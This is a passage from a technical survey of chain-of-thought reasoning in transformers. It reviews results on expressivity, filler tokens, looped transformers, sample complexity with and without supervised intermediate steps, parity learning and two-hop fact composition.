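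The neuron has the same weights at every step, with one for the latest value, one for the value before that, and so on. This is a problem if it writes the outputs of four gates at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4. The connection from the first gate to the second then uses the same weight as the connection from the second to the third, since both go back one step. Magen and colleagues avoid this by spacing out the gates and having the neuron output 0 at the steps in between. At steps 1, 2, 5 and 7, for instance, every pair of gates is a different distance apart, so each of the six connections has its own weight. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a Sidon set, and one with s members can fit into a range of about s².

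Although the neuron is simple, it needs roughly one weight for every possible connection in the circuit, and a fixed procedure must first put the input into a suitable format. Magen and colleagues prove that about s² steps are necessary, but only for simulations that reuse each gate's output directly in this way. Other kinds of simulation might need fewer.

### Filler tokens, extra layers and loops

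Besides written steps, a model can get more computation from filler tokens, which are meaningless symbols, such as dots, added before the answer. They give the network more positions to process in parallel. But a dot is the same whatever the network has computed, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer back to the first.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many filler tokens, such as dots, can solve exactly the problems in TC0, if their precision grows at least as fast as log n. Filler can therefore help with problems that need a lot of parallel work, but not with the permutation problem unless TC0 equals NC1. Li and colleagues use the difference between filler and real steps to explain why, in an early experiment by Wei and colleagues, a model that wrote only dots did no better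 than one that answered directly. In Amiri and colleagues' parity experiments, dots helped much less than real steps, even when dots far outnumbered input bits.

Extra layers add serial work, but the designer must choose their number in advance. A looped transformer avoids this limit by running the same block of layers repeatedly, feeding its internal results back in without turning them into tokens. If it runs the block about log n times, it can solve the permutation problem with the tree of pairwise products. More generally, Svete and colleagues prove that a looped transformer with filler tokens and (log n)^d loops matches majority-gate circuits whose depth grows like (log n)^d.

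*To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares chain of thought with looped transformers on computations represented as graphs, in which each node is a simple operation. Chain of thought works out one node at a time, so it needs a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. A looped transformer works out a whole level at once, so it needs a number of loops proportional to the graph's depth. However, its intermediate results must fit into a fixed number of positions, while chain of thought can add positions by generating more tokens.

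For 1,024 permutations, the loop needs about ten rounds and the chain about 1,024 steps, but the loop does more work per round because it processes every position each time. A single attention layer compares about 10.5 million pairs of positions over the ten rounds, versus about 2.1 million over the whole chain if the model stores its earlier results. The loop would finish sooner on hardware with enough parallel capacity, but the chain would use less computation overall.

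With equal numbers of loops and steps, a looped transformer can do at least as much as a chain on problems with one right answer. Xu and Sato find that chains have an advantage when the task is to draw a random solution to a problem, with all solutions about equally likely. A chain can build the solution piece by piece and sample each piece, whereas a looped transformer is deterministic.

Chains also lengthen the text with every step, which loops do not. Brösamle and Eckstein study a model that occasionally writes a summary, discards the rest and continues from the summary. They prove that the context it needs then grows with the memory the computation requires, not with its running time. A computation that takes a million steps but uses only 1,000 cells of memory would need a context length proportional to 1,000.

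### Existence and training

Most of these proofs construct a network with hand-chosen weights, which training may not find, as Merrill and Sabharwal note. Brösamle and Eckstein give the example of finite automata, which sufficiently deep transformers can simulate in one pass but have difficulty learning.

Brösamle and Eckstein show that rounding to the commonly used 16-bit format can break some earlier constructions for simulating Turing machines, even on short texts, because they rely on tiny differences between attention scores. In their own construction, the network's depth and width instead grow logarithmically with context length. It tolerates this rounding for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens, so realistic precision does not by itself prevent transformers from simulating Turing machines.

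Intermediate steps add no expressive power for problems that a transformer can already solve in one pass, such as multiplication and parity. Multiplication is in TC0 for numbers of any length, and ordinary attention can in principle carry it out directly. But without steps, both problems are hard for transformers to learn on long inputs. For parity, the difficulty goes away when the training examples include the running parities. Since parity can also be solved without steps, the steps must help training find a solution.

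## Do intermediate steps shown in training make a task easier to learn?

Training examples that include intermediate steps may reveal more about the rule being learned, so a model may need fewer of them. The steps may also make the rule easier to find, even when the answers alone are enough to determine it. Most theorems are about the number of examples, but making the rule easier to find seems to matter more.

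### One rule applied T times

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up the framework that most of this work uses. A next-token generator f is a fixed rule that takes any string of tokens and returns the next one. It starts from an input x and runs T times, and each new token goes onto the end of the string:

z₁ = f(x), z₂ = f(x, z₁), …, z_T = f(x, z₁, …, z_{T−1}).

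The last token, z_T, is the answer. The learner knows a class of possible generators and has to work out which one produced the training data. Each training example consists of x and z_T under end-to-end supervision, or x and all T tokens under chain supervision. In both cases, the learner is tested only on whether it predicts z_T correctly for new inputs. In the formulas for sample complexity, ε is the allowed error rate and 1 − δ is the required confidence.

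The same generator produces every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token, so one chain of T steps provides T examples of a single rule. If each step had its own rule, the number of training examples needed would grow in proportion to T, even if they included the chains.

This framework compares two kinds of training data, not two ways of answering. A learner may return either a generator that writes out T tokens or a function that maps x directly to the answer. The theorems therefore do not show that writing steps helps a model that was not trained on chains.

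### How many examples are enough

The bounds depend on how rich the class of generators is. For rules with two possible outputs, the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of outputs. For example, the class of rules "1 if the number is at least c" has VC dimension 1. A single number can get either output, depending on c, but no c gives 1 to the smaller of two numbers and 0 to the larger. For ordinary one-step prediction with VC dimension d, the sample complexity is (d + log(1/δ))/ε, up to a constant factor.

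*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, by Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, gives an example in which chains help as much as they can. Each generator has a hidden infinite sequence of bits. If the input matches the beginning of the sequence, the generator returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose the sequence starts with 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and the generator runs for T = 3 steps, adding each bit it returns to the input. Starting from 0, 0, 0, it produces 1, 0, 1.

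| Input | Chain | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The three answers are three separate bits of the hidden sequence, and any combination is possible. A learner with end-to-end supervision has to see each of them, but the chain for 000 contains all three. The class of generators has VC dimension 1 for any single step and exactly T for the answers after T steps.

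Joshi and colleagues prove that it never gets worse than this. With d as the VC dimension of the generators, and leaving out constant factors, the number of examples is at most

- (d · T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε with end-to-end supervision,
- (d · log T · log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε with chain supervision.

They also show that for some classes, any learner with end-to-end supervision needs about d · T examples. This applies both to direct regression on the answers and to a learner that generates its own steps.

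The proof counts how many different behaviours a class can produce on the training examples, because the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of that count. Sauer's lemma limits a class of VC dimension d to at most (eN/d)^d behaviours on N inputs. With chain supervision, m examples of T steps each give the next token for mT strings, so N is mT and the logarithm grows like d · log T. With only the answers, the strings in between could be any of up to 2^T continuations of each input, so N can be as large as m · 2^T and the logarithm grows like d · T. For d = 10, T = 50 and m = 1,000, the bound on the count is about 2^137 with chains and 2^581 without them.

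Later papers settled how much the number of examples needed depends on T. The table shows how this number grows when there are two possible tokens, leaving out ε and δ.

| Work | End-to-end supervision | Chain supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | At most d · T | At most d · log T |
| *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* | Almost any rate from constant to linear in T | Independent of T, but with an extra factor that can be exponential in d |
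| Li; Altabaa and colleagues | | d, the best possible |

The intermediate end-to-end rates come from restricting the hidden-sequence example. If a 1 can occur in at most about √T places within any stretch of T positions, the VC dimension of the answers also grows like √T. Almost every rate that never decreases, and at most doubles when T doubles, occurs for some class. How many examples chains save therefore depends on the task, and for some classes the saving does not grow with T.

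*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proves the bound in the last row. Up to a constant factor, learning to generate a long chain takes no more examples than learning to predict one token, even if a single wrong token anywhere in the chain counts as failure. Li's learner is impractical, however, because for every new prompt it has to build a graph of all the chains the class could produce on that prompt and the training prompts.

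*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same bound with a simple method, which trains about log₂(2T/δ) generators on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, this takes 18 generators. A single generator that fits all the training chains can need log T times as many examples, as Li shows, because it must be right at every step. The majority vote is correct if most of the generators are right at each step, and different ones may fail at different steps.

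These savings are smaller if one counts tokens instead of examples. End-to-end supervision needs at most about d · T examples and chain supervision needs at least about d, so chains reduce the number of examples by at most a factor of about T. But each chain contains T times as many tokens as an answer. In the table of hidden bits, the learner needs three bits either way, and the chain supplies them in one example.

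### Inputs chosen by an adversary

The bounds so far assume that training and test inputs come from the same distribution. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) drop this assumption in *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. An adversary picks each input. The learner predicts the final token, then sees either the right answer or the whole chain. For one-step prediction, the best possible upper bound on the total number of mistakes equals the Littlestone dimension, L.

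If the learner sees the chains, it makes at most L mistakes, however long the chains are. It keeps a list of all generators that fit the feedback so far. For each input, it groups them by the chain they would produce and predicts the chain of the group with the highest Littlestone dimension. At most one group can have the same dimension as the whole list, so each mistake lowers the list's dimension, which starts at L, by at least one. If the learner sees only the answers, it makes at most about L · log(L · T) mistakes, and again almost any slower rate occurs for some class.

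Randomness greatly changes the end-to-end result. Doron-Arad and colleagues construct a pair of random generators that a learner can easily tell apart from single next tokens. When the learner sees only the token after T steps, for odd T, its total loss over about 4^T rounds exceeds the best possible by about 2^T. The excess is only about 2^(−T) per round, but it persists for exponentially many rounds. Training on chains prevents this. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that if n examples are enough to predict one token with an excess log loss of ε/T, then n chains are enough to predict the answer with an excess log loss of ε.

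### How much a chain reveals

Bounds in terms of VC dimension hold for the worst class and the worst distribution, so they do not show whether a given kind of chain is worth collecting. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure this directly. Take a wrong rule h, and let p be the probability that it matches the true rule on both the chain and the answer for a random input. The rule then fits m training examples by chance with probability p^m. The chain-of-thought information I(ε) is the smallest value of −log p among all rules whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs. If the class H of possible rules is finite, the number of examples

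m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

is enough. Each bad rule survives with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)), so the probability that any of them survives is at most |H| times that, which is δ.

Suppose there are a million rules, and every bad one gives a wrong answer on slightly more than 1% of inputs but a wrong chain on half of all inputs. With δ = 0.01, the learner needs 27 examples with chains and about 1,800 without. Chains unrelated to the answer save no examples, but if a chain writes out the entire rule, one example is enough. Altabaa and colleagues simulated learning with finite automata and repeated linear rules, and the savings closely matched the predictions.

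I(ε) is never less than ε, so chains cannot increase the number of examples needed, as long as the class contains the rule that produced them. All the bounds above assume this condition, called the well-specified case, and also assume that every training chain is correct. If the class can fit the answers but none of the chains, choosing the rule with the fewest wrong chains gives no guarantee, because every rule has the same score, including those that always answer wrongly. A learner that ignores the chains keeps the usual guarantee. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) studies a related problem, in which different thinkers write the chains, which may not all follow a single rule.

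Even correct chains can be harder to learn than the answers. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* describes a class with infinite VC dimension in which every generator gives the same answer whenever T is even. A learner can then predict the answer without seeing any examples, but no number of examples is enough to learn the chains.

### When the answers suffice but the search is hard

Joshi and colleagues prove that for a class with a finite number |F| of generators, (2/ε)(log |F| + log(1/δ)) examples are enough, whether or not they show the intermediate steps. This bound does not depend on the chain length T. A network with P weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16P) settings, so the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to P. But the bound assumes that the learner can find a setting that fits all the answers, which may take far too long.

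Joshi and colleagues show how large this problem can be for a simple generator, which outputs 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits reaches a threshold. With chain supervision, every token gives a linear inequality for the unknown weights. For example, if the last three bits were 1, 0, 1 and the next was 1, then the weights of the first and third bits must add to at least the threshold. Linear programming can find weights that satisfy every inequality in polynomial time. With only the final answer, most of the inequalities contain bits the learner does not know.

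No polynomial-time learner can succeed from the answers alone unless constant-depth threshold circuits are also easy to learn, and an efficient method for learning those would break RSA encryption. The result covers every kind of polynomial-time learner, including one that predicts the answer directly. Joshi and colleagues call the difference in computation "perhaps the biggest advantage of Chain-of-Thought training". The effect on sample complexity is modest by comparison. About d² examples are enough when training on answers alone and about d when training on chains, but Joshi and colleagues left open whether that difference is real. In the adversarial setting, Doron-Arad and colleagues find that the number of mistakes grows like d² with or without chains.

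### Finding 32 hidden bits by gradient descent

People train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient descent can fail on problems that other algorithms solve quickly, and k-parity is the standard example. The input is d random bits, each written as +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them, at fixed positions that the learner does not know.

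Suppose the positions are 2, 5, 7 and 9. A model that multiplies bits 2, 5, 7 and 8 has three of the four positions right, but it matches the true answer exactly half the time. A model with all four wrong does equally well, so accuracy doesn't show whether a model is getting closer.

The same problem shows up in the gradient. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the average of (output − answer) · g(x), where g(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the weights. Only one term, the average of answer · g(x), depends on the hidden positions. Parities of different sets of bits are uncorrelated over random inputs, so no fixed function can correlate strongly with many of them at once. Averaged over the N possible sets of positions, the square of that term is at most the average of g(x)² divided by N.

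For 32 hidden positions among 64, N is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the informative part is typically less than a billionth of the size that g would allow. Chance correlations in a sample of 100,000 examples are around 0.003, which is millions of times larger.

The answers do contain enough information to identify the true set of positions. A wrong set fits each example with probability 1/2, so after 68 examples there is a better than 99% chance that only the true set fits them all. Kim and Suzuki (2025) point out in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that Gaussian elimination finds the set efficiently. It combines equations from different examples, whereas the gradient they study averages over examples that the model processes separately.

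Kim and Suzuki then add partial products to the training data. For positions 2, 5, 7 and 9, these are x₂ · x₅ and x₇ · x₉, followed by the product of the two. If the four bits are −1, +1, −1 and −1, the three products are −1, +1 and −1. With 32 positions, there are 31 products in five levels.

Each of these steps only requires finding two positions. A partial product multiplied by the two bits it came from equals 1 in every example. For any other pair, the result averages around 1/√n over n examples. There are only 2,016 pairs among 64 bits, so a few dozen examples are enough to identify the right one.

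Kim and Suzuki's one-layer transformer can pick up this signal from the gradient. At the start, its attention is spread evenly over all earlier positions, and the gradient contains just these three-way averages. One large update moves the attention to the two correct positions for every step at once. A fixed feed-forward function then turns the average of the two bits into their product, giving +1 if the average is 1 or −1, and −1 if it is 0. Kim and Suzuki prove that, with teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, this single update brings the error close to zero for large d.

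Without teacher forcing, the transformer has to compute later products from its own earlier outputs, which are useless at first. Kim and Suzuki add a filter that sets a level's outputs to zero until the level below starts producing informative values. The transformer then learns one level per update and finishes after log₂ k updates, or five for 32 positions. The training loss still compares every step with its true value, so this method also uses chain supervision.

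Kim and Suzuki also prove that training on the answers alone is hard if each gradient can contain small errors chosen to do the most harm. With exponentially many examples, no polynomial number of updates is enough to learn the task. For realistic amounts of data, the theorem is much weaker. Comparing it with their one-step result requires more than d¹¹ examples, or about 7 × 10¹⁹ for 64 bits, and even then the theorem shows only that the number of updates needed grows at least as fast as a small power of d.

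Their experiments give better evidence about practical sizes. They trained four versions of the transformer on 100,000 64-bit examples, with 32 relevant bits in each.

| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Loss on the final answer only | No better than chance |
| Loss on all steps, no teacher forcing | Learned some early steps, then became unstable; answer no better than chance |
| Loss on all steps, with teacher forcing | Solved |
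| Loss on all steps, with the filter | Solved |

The model in the first row, like the others, generated a full chain before answering, but it was not trained on what the steps should be, and its outputs settled near zero. The benefit in this experiment therefore came from supervising the steps rather than from having room to write them.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Yang, Li and Wipf (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Provably Enables Learning the (Otherwise) Unlearnable*, study a learner that a transformer can carry out in this way. It computes K fixed features of the input and fits a weighted sum of them to the examples. Without steps, its expected error on the hardest parity of n bits is at least

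1/2 − B · √(K / 2ⁿ),

where B limits the size of the weights. With a million features and B = 1, the bound is uninformative for 20 bits, but for 40 bits it is 0.499. More data does not help, because a fixed set of features cannot represent all 2ⁿ parities.

One intermediate step is enough to make the task learnable. That step copies the relevant bits and replaces all others with 1, so the answer is the product of the whole row. Choosing which bits to copy is a linear problem. Multiplying the whole row is the same function for every parity, so one of the fixed features can compute it.

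Despite the paper's title, this limit applies to one kind of shallow learner, not to direct prediction in general. A transformer with suitable weights can compute parity in one pass, and the bound doesn't apply to networks that learn their own features. The intermediate step also marks the relevant bits in every example, and finding those bits is the hard part of the task.

Yang and colleagues tested the same step on GPT-4o, with 100 examples of 10-bit parities in each prompt. With four relevant bits, accuracy was 54% without the step and 94% with it. With all ten bits relevant, the step merely repeated the input, and accuracy was 51% without it and 50% with it. Extra text in the expected format was therefore not enough to improve accuracy. The model both read chains and wrote its own, so these tests do not separate the effect of reading chains from the effect of writing them.

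They also prove that, for a fixed number of steps, the hardest step determines how many examples the learner needs. To test this, they gave GPT-4o ten worked examples of a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications on two integers, and varied how many operations each step combined. It succeeded on 97% of tasks with a single operation. It succeeded on 35% with two operations merged into one step, but on 56% with eight operations shown one at a time. Longer chains also reduced accuracy by more than the errors of separate steps would explain, since eight independent steps with 97% accuracy each would have given 78%.

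## Which patterns in the data favour steps over a direct answer?

Intermediate steps can help when a model's training text often mentions A with B and B with C, but never A with C. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries rarely describe the climate of the capital. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" then needs only a fact about Paris, which appears often in its training text. To answer directly, it needs a link between France and the capital's climate, which may not appear anywhere in that text.

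If A affects C only through B, the two known links determine the missing one:

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(B | A) · P(C | B).

An ideal predictor could therefore work out the direct answer from the same data. But next-token training only corrects predictions that come up in the text, so it doesn't directly correct a model's estimate of C from A. Every mention of A with B, or of B with C, does improve an estimate that a rollout can use.

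### A theorem about pairs never seen together

Prystawski and colleagues turn this into a theorem about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. Every training sample shows two neighbouring variables. The learner chooses the distribution q that minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q),

where H(p, q) is the expected log loss of q on samples from p. Here p is the distribution of the training samples and u is uniform over all possible sequences, so the second term pulls q towards even probabilities. For neighbouring variables, the best q is a weighted average of the true probabilities and uniform ones. For variables that never appear together, only the second term applies, and q treats every value as equally likely.

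Suppose A, B and C are binary variables, where B copies A and C copies B, each with probability 0.8. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A learner that puts a weight of 0.8 on the truth and 0.2 on uniform probabilities estimates 0.74 for each link. Averaging over B gives 0.74² + 0.26², or about 0.615, while the direct estimate is 0.5. The error is 0.065 with steps and 0.18 without.

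The steps do better here because their estimate still gives the truth a weight of 0.8² = 0.64. Each further link multiplies this weight by 0.8, so after ten links it is 0.11 and the steps remove about a tenth of the direct estimate's bias. Zhang and colleagues analyse such trade-offs in general by splitting the risk of a chain into a benefit and a harm.

The proof also assumes that the columns of each table of transition probabilities add up to 1, as the rows always do. Without this assumption, the theorem can fail. Suppose B is 1 with probability 0.2 when A is 1, and C is 1 with probability 0.9 when B is 1 and 0.4 when B is 0. The true probability that C is 1 when A is 1 is then 0.5. The direct estimate is also 0.5, by coincidence, while the steps give 0.524. Prystawski and colleagues note that they could relax the assumption for a learner that falls back on each variable's overall frequencies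 instead of uniform probabilities.

Bias is also only part of the error. A single sampled chain in the copying example gives an estimate of 0.74 or 0.26, depending on the value it draws for B. Its expected squared error is 0.049, compared with 0.032 for the direct estimate. Averaging two chains reduces it to 0.026. In Prystawski and colleagues' experiments, steps also did worse than direct prediction with one or two chains, and better with more than three.

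### Training on small neighbourhoods

The experiments used Bayes nets, which are networks of variables joined by arrows. Each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. Prystawski and colleagues generated nets with 100 binary variables and 100 random arrows, kept ten with strong dependencies, and trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each. Each sample was a list of lines such as "X42=1".

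Each sample covered one neighbourhood, made up of a random variable and those within a few arrows of it, with about a fifth left out at random. In each net, 25 pairs of strongly related variables never appeared in the same sample. The test was to estimate the probabilities of one variable in such a pair from the value of the other. The model did this in four ways, averaging ten chains wherever it generated steps:

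- It answered directly.
- It first generated values for the variables that connect the pair.
- It chose for itself which variables to generate, and stopped when it reached the target.
- It generated values for irrelevant variables.

Both kinds of relevant steps clearly beat direct prediction, and the model did about as well with its own choice of variables as with the ideal ones. Irrelevant variables did not help, so the gain did not come from the extra tokens alone.

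Prystawski and colleagues then changed the training samples. In one control, each sample contained nearly all the variables. In another, the neighbourhoods came from a different net, so variables that appeared together were often only weakly related.

| Training samples | Effect of steps on unseen pairs | Direct prediction's squared error on strongly related pairs it had seen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct neighbourhoods | Large improvement | 0.003–0.004 |
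| Nearly all variables | Little or none | 0.013 |
| Neighbourhoods from another net | Little or none | 0.052–0.056 |

The test pairs were missing from all three kinds of training data, so a missing pair is not enough to make steps useful. The model must also have learned good intermediate links between the two variables. When it had often seen two variables together, direct prediction was almost perfect, which left little for steps to improve.

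The trained network was better at direct prediction than the theorem's learner. With correct neighbourhoods, its direct estimates for unseen pairs had a mean squared distance of about 0.115 from each variable's overall frequency, so it had not simply fallen back on those frequencies. With neighbourhoods from another net, the distance was only 0.02 to 0.03. Steps still gave better estimates, but the choice of strongly related pairs favoured them, because the overall frequency is already nearly right for weakly related variables.

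Local samples also reduced the amount of training needed. After training on about 200 million tokens of local samples, the model using steps did as well as direct prediction did after about 650 million tokens of samples that showed every variable, including both members of each test pair. With more training than that, direct prediction could do better.

### Joining two facts in one pass

Larger language models show the same gap. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts in separate documents. One document might state that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in the city of Showing. The training data also included worked examples of questions that combined two facts about other characters. The models recalled the single facts perfectly and did well on new two-fact questions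 when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer such questions directly, such as by naming the city where Russ's spouse was born, they did no better than chance.

The order in which a model stores facts does not seem to fully explain the failure. A single pass runs through the layers in order, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the pass reaches Hay's name too late to look up the birthplace. But facts stored at random would be in the right order half the time, which should give an accuracy of about 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the marriages in earlier layers than the birthplaces, and it still failed.

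*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation, based on small transformers trained from scratch. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus two-fact questions built from some of them. The models learned to answer new two-fact questions if the second fact had appeared in other two-fact questions during training, even if the first had not. They kept failing when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

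The network had usually identified the intermediate entity by the fifth of its eight layers. It then had to look up the second fact in its upper layers, but training on single facts does not teach those layers to do so, because the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. Writing out the intermediate entity avoids the problem by feeding it back in as a token at the first layer, where the lookup works. Running the same four layers twice also solved the problem, so a looped network can learn to join such facts without writing anything.

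In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues tested whether more varied training text could teach a standard network to combine facts. They trained GPT-2-sized models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts correctly, but only about 1% of questions that required two, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding training text that combined two facts raised accuracy on two-fact questions that fine-tuning had not covered to as much as 76% for the people in that text. For everyone else, accuracy stayed at 1–2%. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts.

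Direct answers do sometimes work, though. Balesni and colleagues found that models answered two-fact questions directly at above-chance rates when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary pretraining, Llama 3 8B answered about 20% of these questions directly. For example, it could learn that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala and then name the creator of Scala.

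Steps can also help models solve problems of a length they did not see in training. In *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on problems of two lengths and tested them on a length in between. Models trained only on questions and answers scored about 80% on the lengths they had seen and 10% on the new one. Models trained on detailed steps did much better on the new length, because the steps for a shorter problem also occur at the start of a longer one.

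If chains work by joining short links, their overall order should matter little to a model reading a finished chain. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this with Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. In one setup, they put an existing chain in the prompt and changed the order of its words.

| Chain in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% |
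| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% |
| Original order | 84.2% |

Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the benefit came from something more specific than related vocabulary. A shuffled chain still contains its intermediate results. For 7 × 26, these include 140 and 42, which the model that wrote the chain had to work out before it could add them. The experiment therefore does not show that a model could generate the steps in any order.

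### One rule repeated, or a new rule at each step

In the cases above, the direct predictor has few or no examples that connect the question to the answer. Wang, Dong and Lei (2026), in *When does Chain-of-Thought Help*, give the predictor such examples and ask how many it needs. They model a task as a Markov chain, which moves at random between k states. The next state depends only on the current one and the rule for that step. The chain reaches the answer after T steps, and the learner must name the most probable final state for every starting state.

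All the examples are in the prompt and follow the same sequence of rules. An example shows only the first and last states if it has no steps, and the whole path if it does. In both cases, the learner counts how often each state followed another and chooses the one that followed most often.

How many observations this takes depends on the margin, the gap in probability between the best choice and the runner-up. With a margin of Δ, about log(k/δ)/Δ² observations from a state are enough. If only a fraction μ of examples start from that state, the learner needs 1/μ times as many examples. Leaving out constant factors, these numbers of examples are sufficient:

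| What the examples show | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| First and last states only | log(k/δ) / (μ · Δ_Q²) |
| Whole paths, same rule at every step | [1/(T · π · Δ_P² · r) + 1/(T · π² · r²)] · log(k/δ) |
| Whole paths, different rule at each step | log(Tk/δ) / (q · Δ²) |

Δ_Q is the smallest margin from start to finish, Δ_P is the smallest margin of the repeated rule, and Δ is the smallest margin at any step when the rules differ. The rarest state has probability μ at the start, π in the long run under the repeated rule, and at least q at every step when the rules differ. The factor r corrects for starting states whose distribution differs from the long-run one, and it approaches 1 as paths get longer.

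When every step uses the same rule, as in Joshi and colleagues' framework, the saving of roughly 1/T comes from pooling observations across steps. A hundred paths of ten steps contain 1,000 observations of that rule. If each step has its own rule, the same paths contain only 100 observations of each, so the factor of 1/T disappears. A log T term also appears, because the learner must get all T rules right. The saving also disappears if one counts observed transitions instead of examples.

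The margins can favour either method, depending on the rules. Wang, Dong and Lei illustrate this with two pairs of 2-by-2 matrices. Each cell below gives the probabilities of moving to state 1 and to state 2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, from state 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.66, 0.34 |
| Pair 1, from state 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.36, 0.64 |
| Pair 2, from state 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.62, 0.38 |
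| Pair 2, from state 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.62, 0.38 |

The first entry in the last column, for example, is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. In Pair 1, the smallest step margin is 0.2 and the smallest end-to-end margin is 0.28. Since the bounds depend on 1/Δ², the margins alone make the bound for learning from whole paths about twice as large as the bound for learning from endpoints. In Pair 2, the step margin is 0.4 and the end-to-end margin is 0.24, which makes the bound for endpoints about 2.8 times as large as the bound for whole paths.

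The comparison depends on how often paths reach each state as well as on the margins. In Pair 2, the first step leads to state 2 only 20% of the time, so few paths show what the second step does from there. With equally likely starting states, 95% confidence and all constants set to 1, the full bounds for Pair 2 are 137 with steps and 128 without. For Pair 1, they are 313 with steps and 94 without. By these bounds, steps have no advantage in either pair.

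Intermediate steps do much better when the process has many noisy steps in a row. Suppose each of five steps keeps the current state with probability 0.8 and otherwise switches it. Each step has a margin of 0.6, but the end-to-end margin is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. On the same scale, the bound is about 1,220 without intermediate steps and 7 with them. If some of the rules instead switch with probability 0.8, the learner can no longer pool the steps, and the bound rises from 7 to 29. That is still far below 1,220, so in this example noise matters more than whether the rule repeats.

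The theorems give numbers of examples that are sufficient, but they do not prove that fewer would fail. A learner given whole paths could also count only their endpoints, so any disadvantage of paths comes from the counting rule.

The theorems also assume that the most probable choice at each step leads to the most probable final state. Suppose the first step goes to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. From A, the process ends in X with probability 0.6 and in Y with probability 0.4, while from B it always ends in Y. Taking the more probable option at each step gives A and then X, but Y is the more probable ending, at 0.64, and more examples would not correct this error.

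Wang, Dong and Lei tested the predictions on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, using made-up two-step rules and 8 to 60 examples per prompt. Steps helped more when both steps used the same rule, and when the rules were noisier. With different rules, the gain was smaller and sometimes absent. Llama 3 8B showed a similar pattern on questions about the largest cities in the largest US states, gaining more from steps when "largest" meant population both times, or area both times, than when the meaning changed. These tasks had only two steps, so they do not show whether the saving grows in proportion to T.

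### Examples that show which task is meant

Examples in a prompt also show the model what the task is. In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the task of doubling a country's telephone code. The example "US = 2" fits this task, but it also fits counting the letters in "US". Adding the step "The US has area code 1" rules out counting letters. Given two examples with such steps, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 162 for Japan, whose code is 81. It failed when the examples gave only questions and answers.

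Hu and colleagues assume that each pretraining document contains several examples of one hidden task. They prove that a perfectly trained model then acts as a Bayesian predictor, averaging the tasks' predictions weighted by how probable each task is given the examples in the prompt. Falck and colleagues' coin-toss experiments suggest that real models may not behave this way.

If the number of possible tasks is finite, the error from not knowing the task shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λn), where n is the number of examples and λ is the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the true task's chains and those of any task that would give different answers. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The error falls exponentially because the examples are independent, so their evidence against a wrong task multiplies. After 20 examples, e^(−λn)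 is 0.14 if λ = 0.1 and 0.002 if λ = 0.3. Leaving out the steps can reduce the distance between two tasks but never increase it.

For a perfectly trained model, examples with steps are therefore at least as good as examples without them on average across tasks, though they can be worse for a particular task. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on equations such as "Paris + Beijing = 118", in which each city stands for its longitude, with ten examples in every prompt.

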